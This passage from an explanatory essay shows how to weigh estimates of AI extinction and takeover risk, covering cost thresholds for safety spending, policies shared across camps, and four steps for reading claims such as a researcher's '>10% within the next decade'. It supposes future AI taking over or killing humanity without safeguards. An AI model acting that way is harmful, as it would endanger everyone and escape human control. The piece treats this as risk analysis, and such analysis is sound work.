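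Often a government only needs to know whether the risk is above some threshold. Suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion and would reduce the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by a tenth. The programme is worth the money if the chance of disaster is above 0.1%. Two advisers who put the risk at 0.4% and 3%, close to the tournament's medians for extinction through AI, should both support it. If the programme cost $1 trillion, the threshold would be 10% and both should oppose it. The government would need to decide which adviser to believe only if the programme cost between about $40 billion and $300 billion, where they would disagree.

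This method requires putting a value on the loss, and people don't agree on one for human extinction. If the loss is infinite, even a one-in-a-billion risk justifies any expense. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. But the example shows why people with very different estimates can support the same policies. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and writers from both camps backed independent audits, transparency from developers and keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own.

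Kapoor and Narayanan have since made it clearer that their objection is not about dates. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They want society to become more resilient to AI failures and misuse. That would be worth doing whether the risk of takeover were 1% or 20%, though at 20% it might not be enough.

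### How to read a present-day claim

The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger as saying that AI could kill all humans and that he "personally think[s] it is >10% within the next decade". Four steps help in reading a claim like this.

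1. **Separate the date from the condition.** Hubinger gave a risk by a date, so his 10% combines two probabilities. If he thinks sufficiently powerful AI is 80% likely within the decade, he must put the conditional risk above 12.5%. If he thinks it is only 20% likely, the conditional risk must be above 50%. It also helps to check for unstated assumptions. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that he considered current risks low and that the 10% applied to future AI without proper safeguards. And he was talking about extinction, so his figure for takeover could be higher. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends asking for the time horizon, the assumptions, the evidence and the exact outcome before comparing two such numbers. Hinton, for example, has given a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years and, on another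 occasion, put "the existential threat" at more than 50%, according to Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*.

2. **Widen the dates.** If Hubinger's 10% came from an 80% chance of such AI and a 12.5% conditional risk, reducing the 80% to 60% would make the ten-year risk 7.5%. The risk over the next two years might go up. Neither change affects his other statement, that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which is about the condition.

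3. **Look up the speaker's scored forecasts.** Forecasts of test results, revenue or the length of task AI can do are the most useful, provided the speaker gave a probability or a range beforehand. Misses in both directions count. A good record is a reason to trust the speaker's dates, and a weaker reason to trust their view of the danger. For someone with no record, the best substitute is the record of similar people, such as the AI experts in the 2022 tournament.

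4. **Ask who is not speaking.** An Anthropic researcher who puts the risk at 1% has little reason to announce it, while one who puts it at 40% may fear losing their job. Anonymous surveys of everyone at the leading AI companies would show whether Hubinger is typical. Until someone publishes them, the closest comparison is with AI researchers in general, whose median was 5% with no deadline at all.
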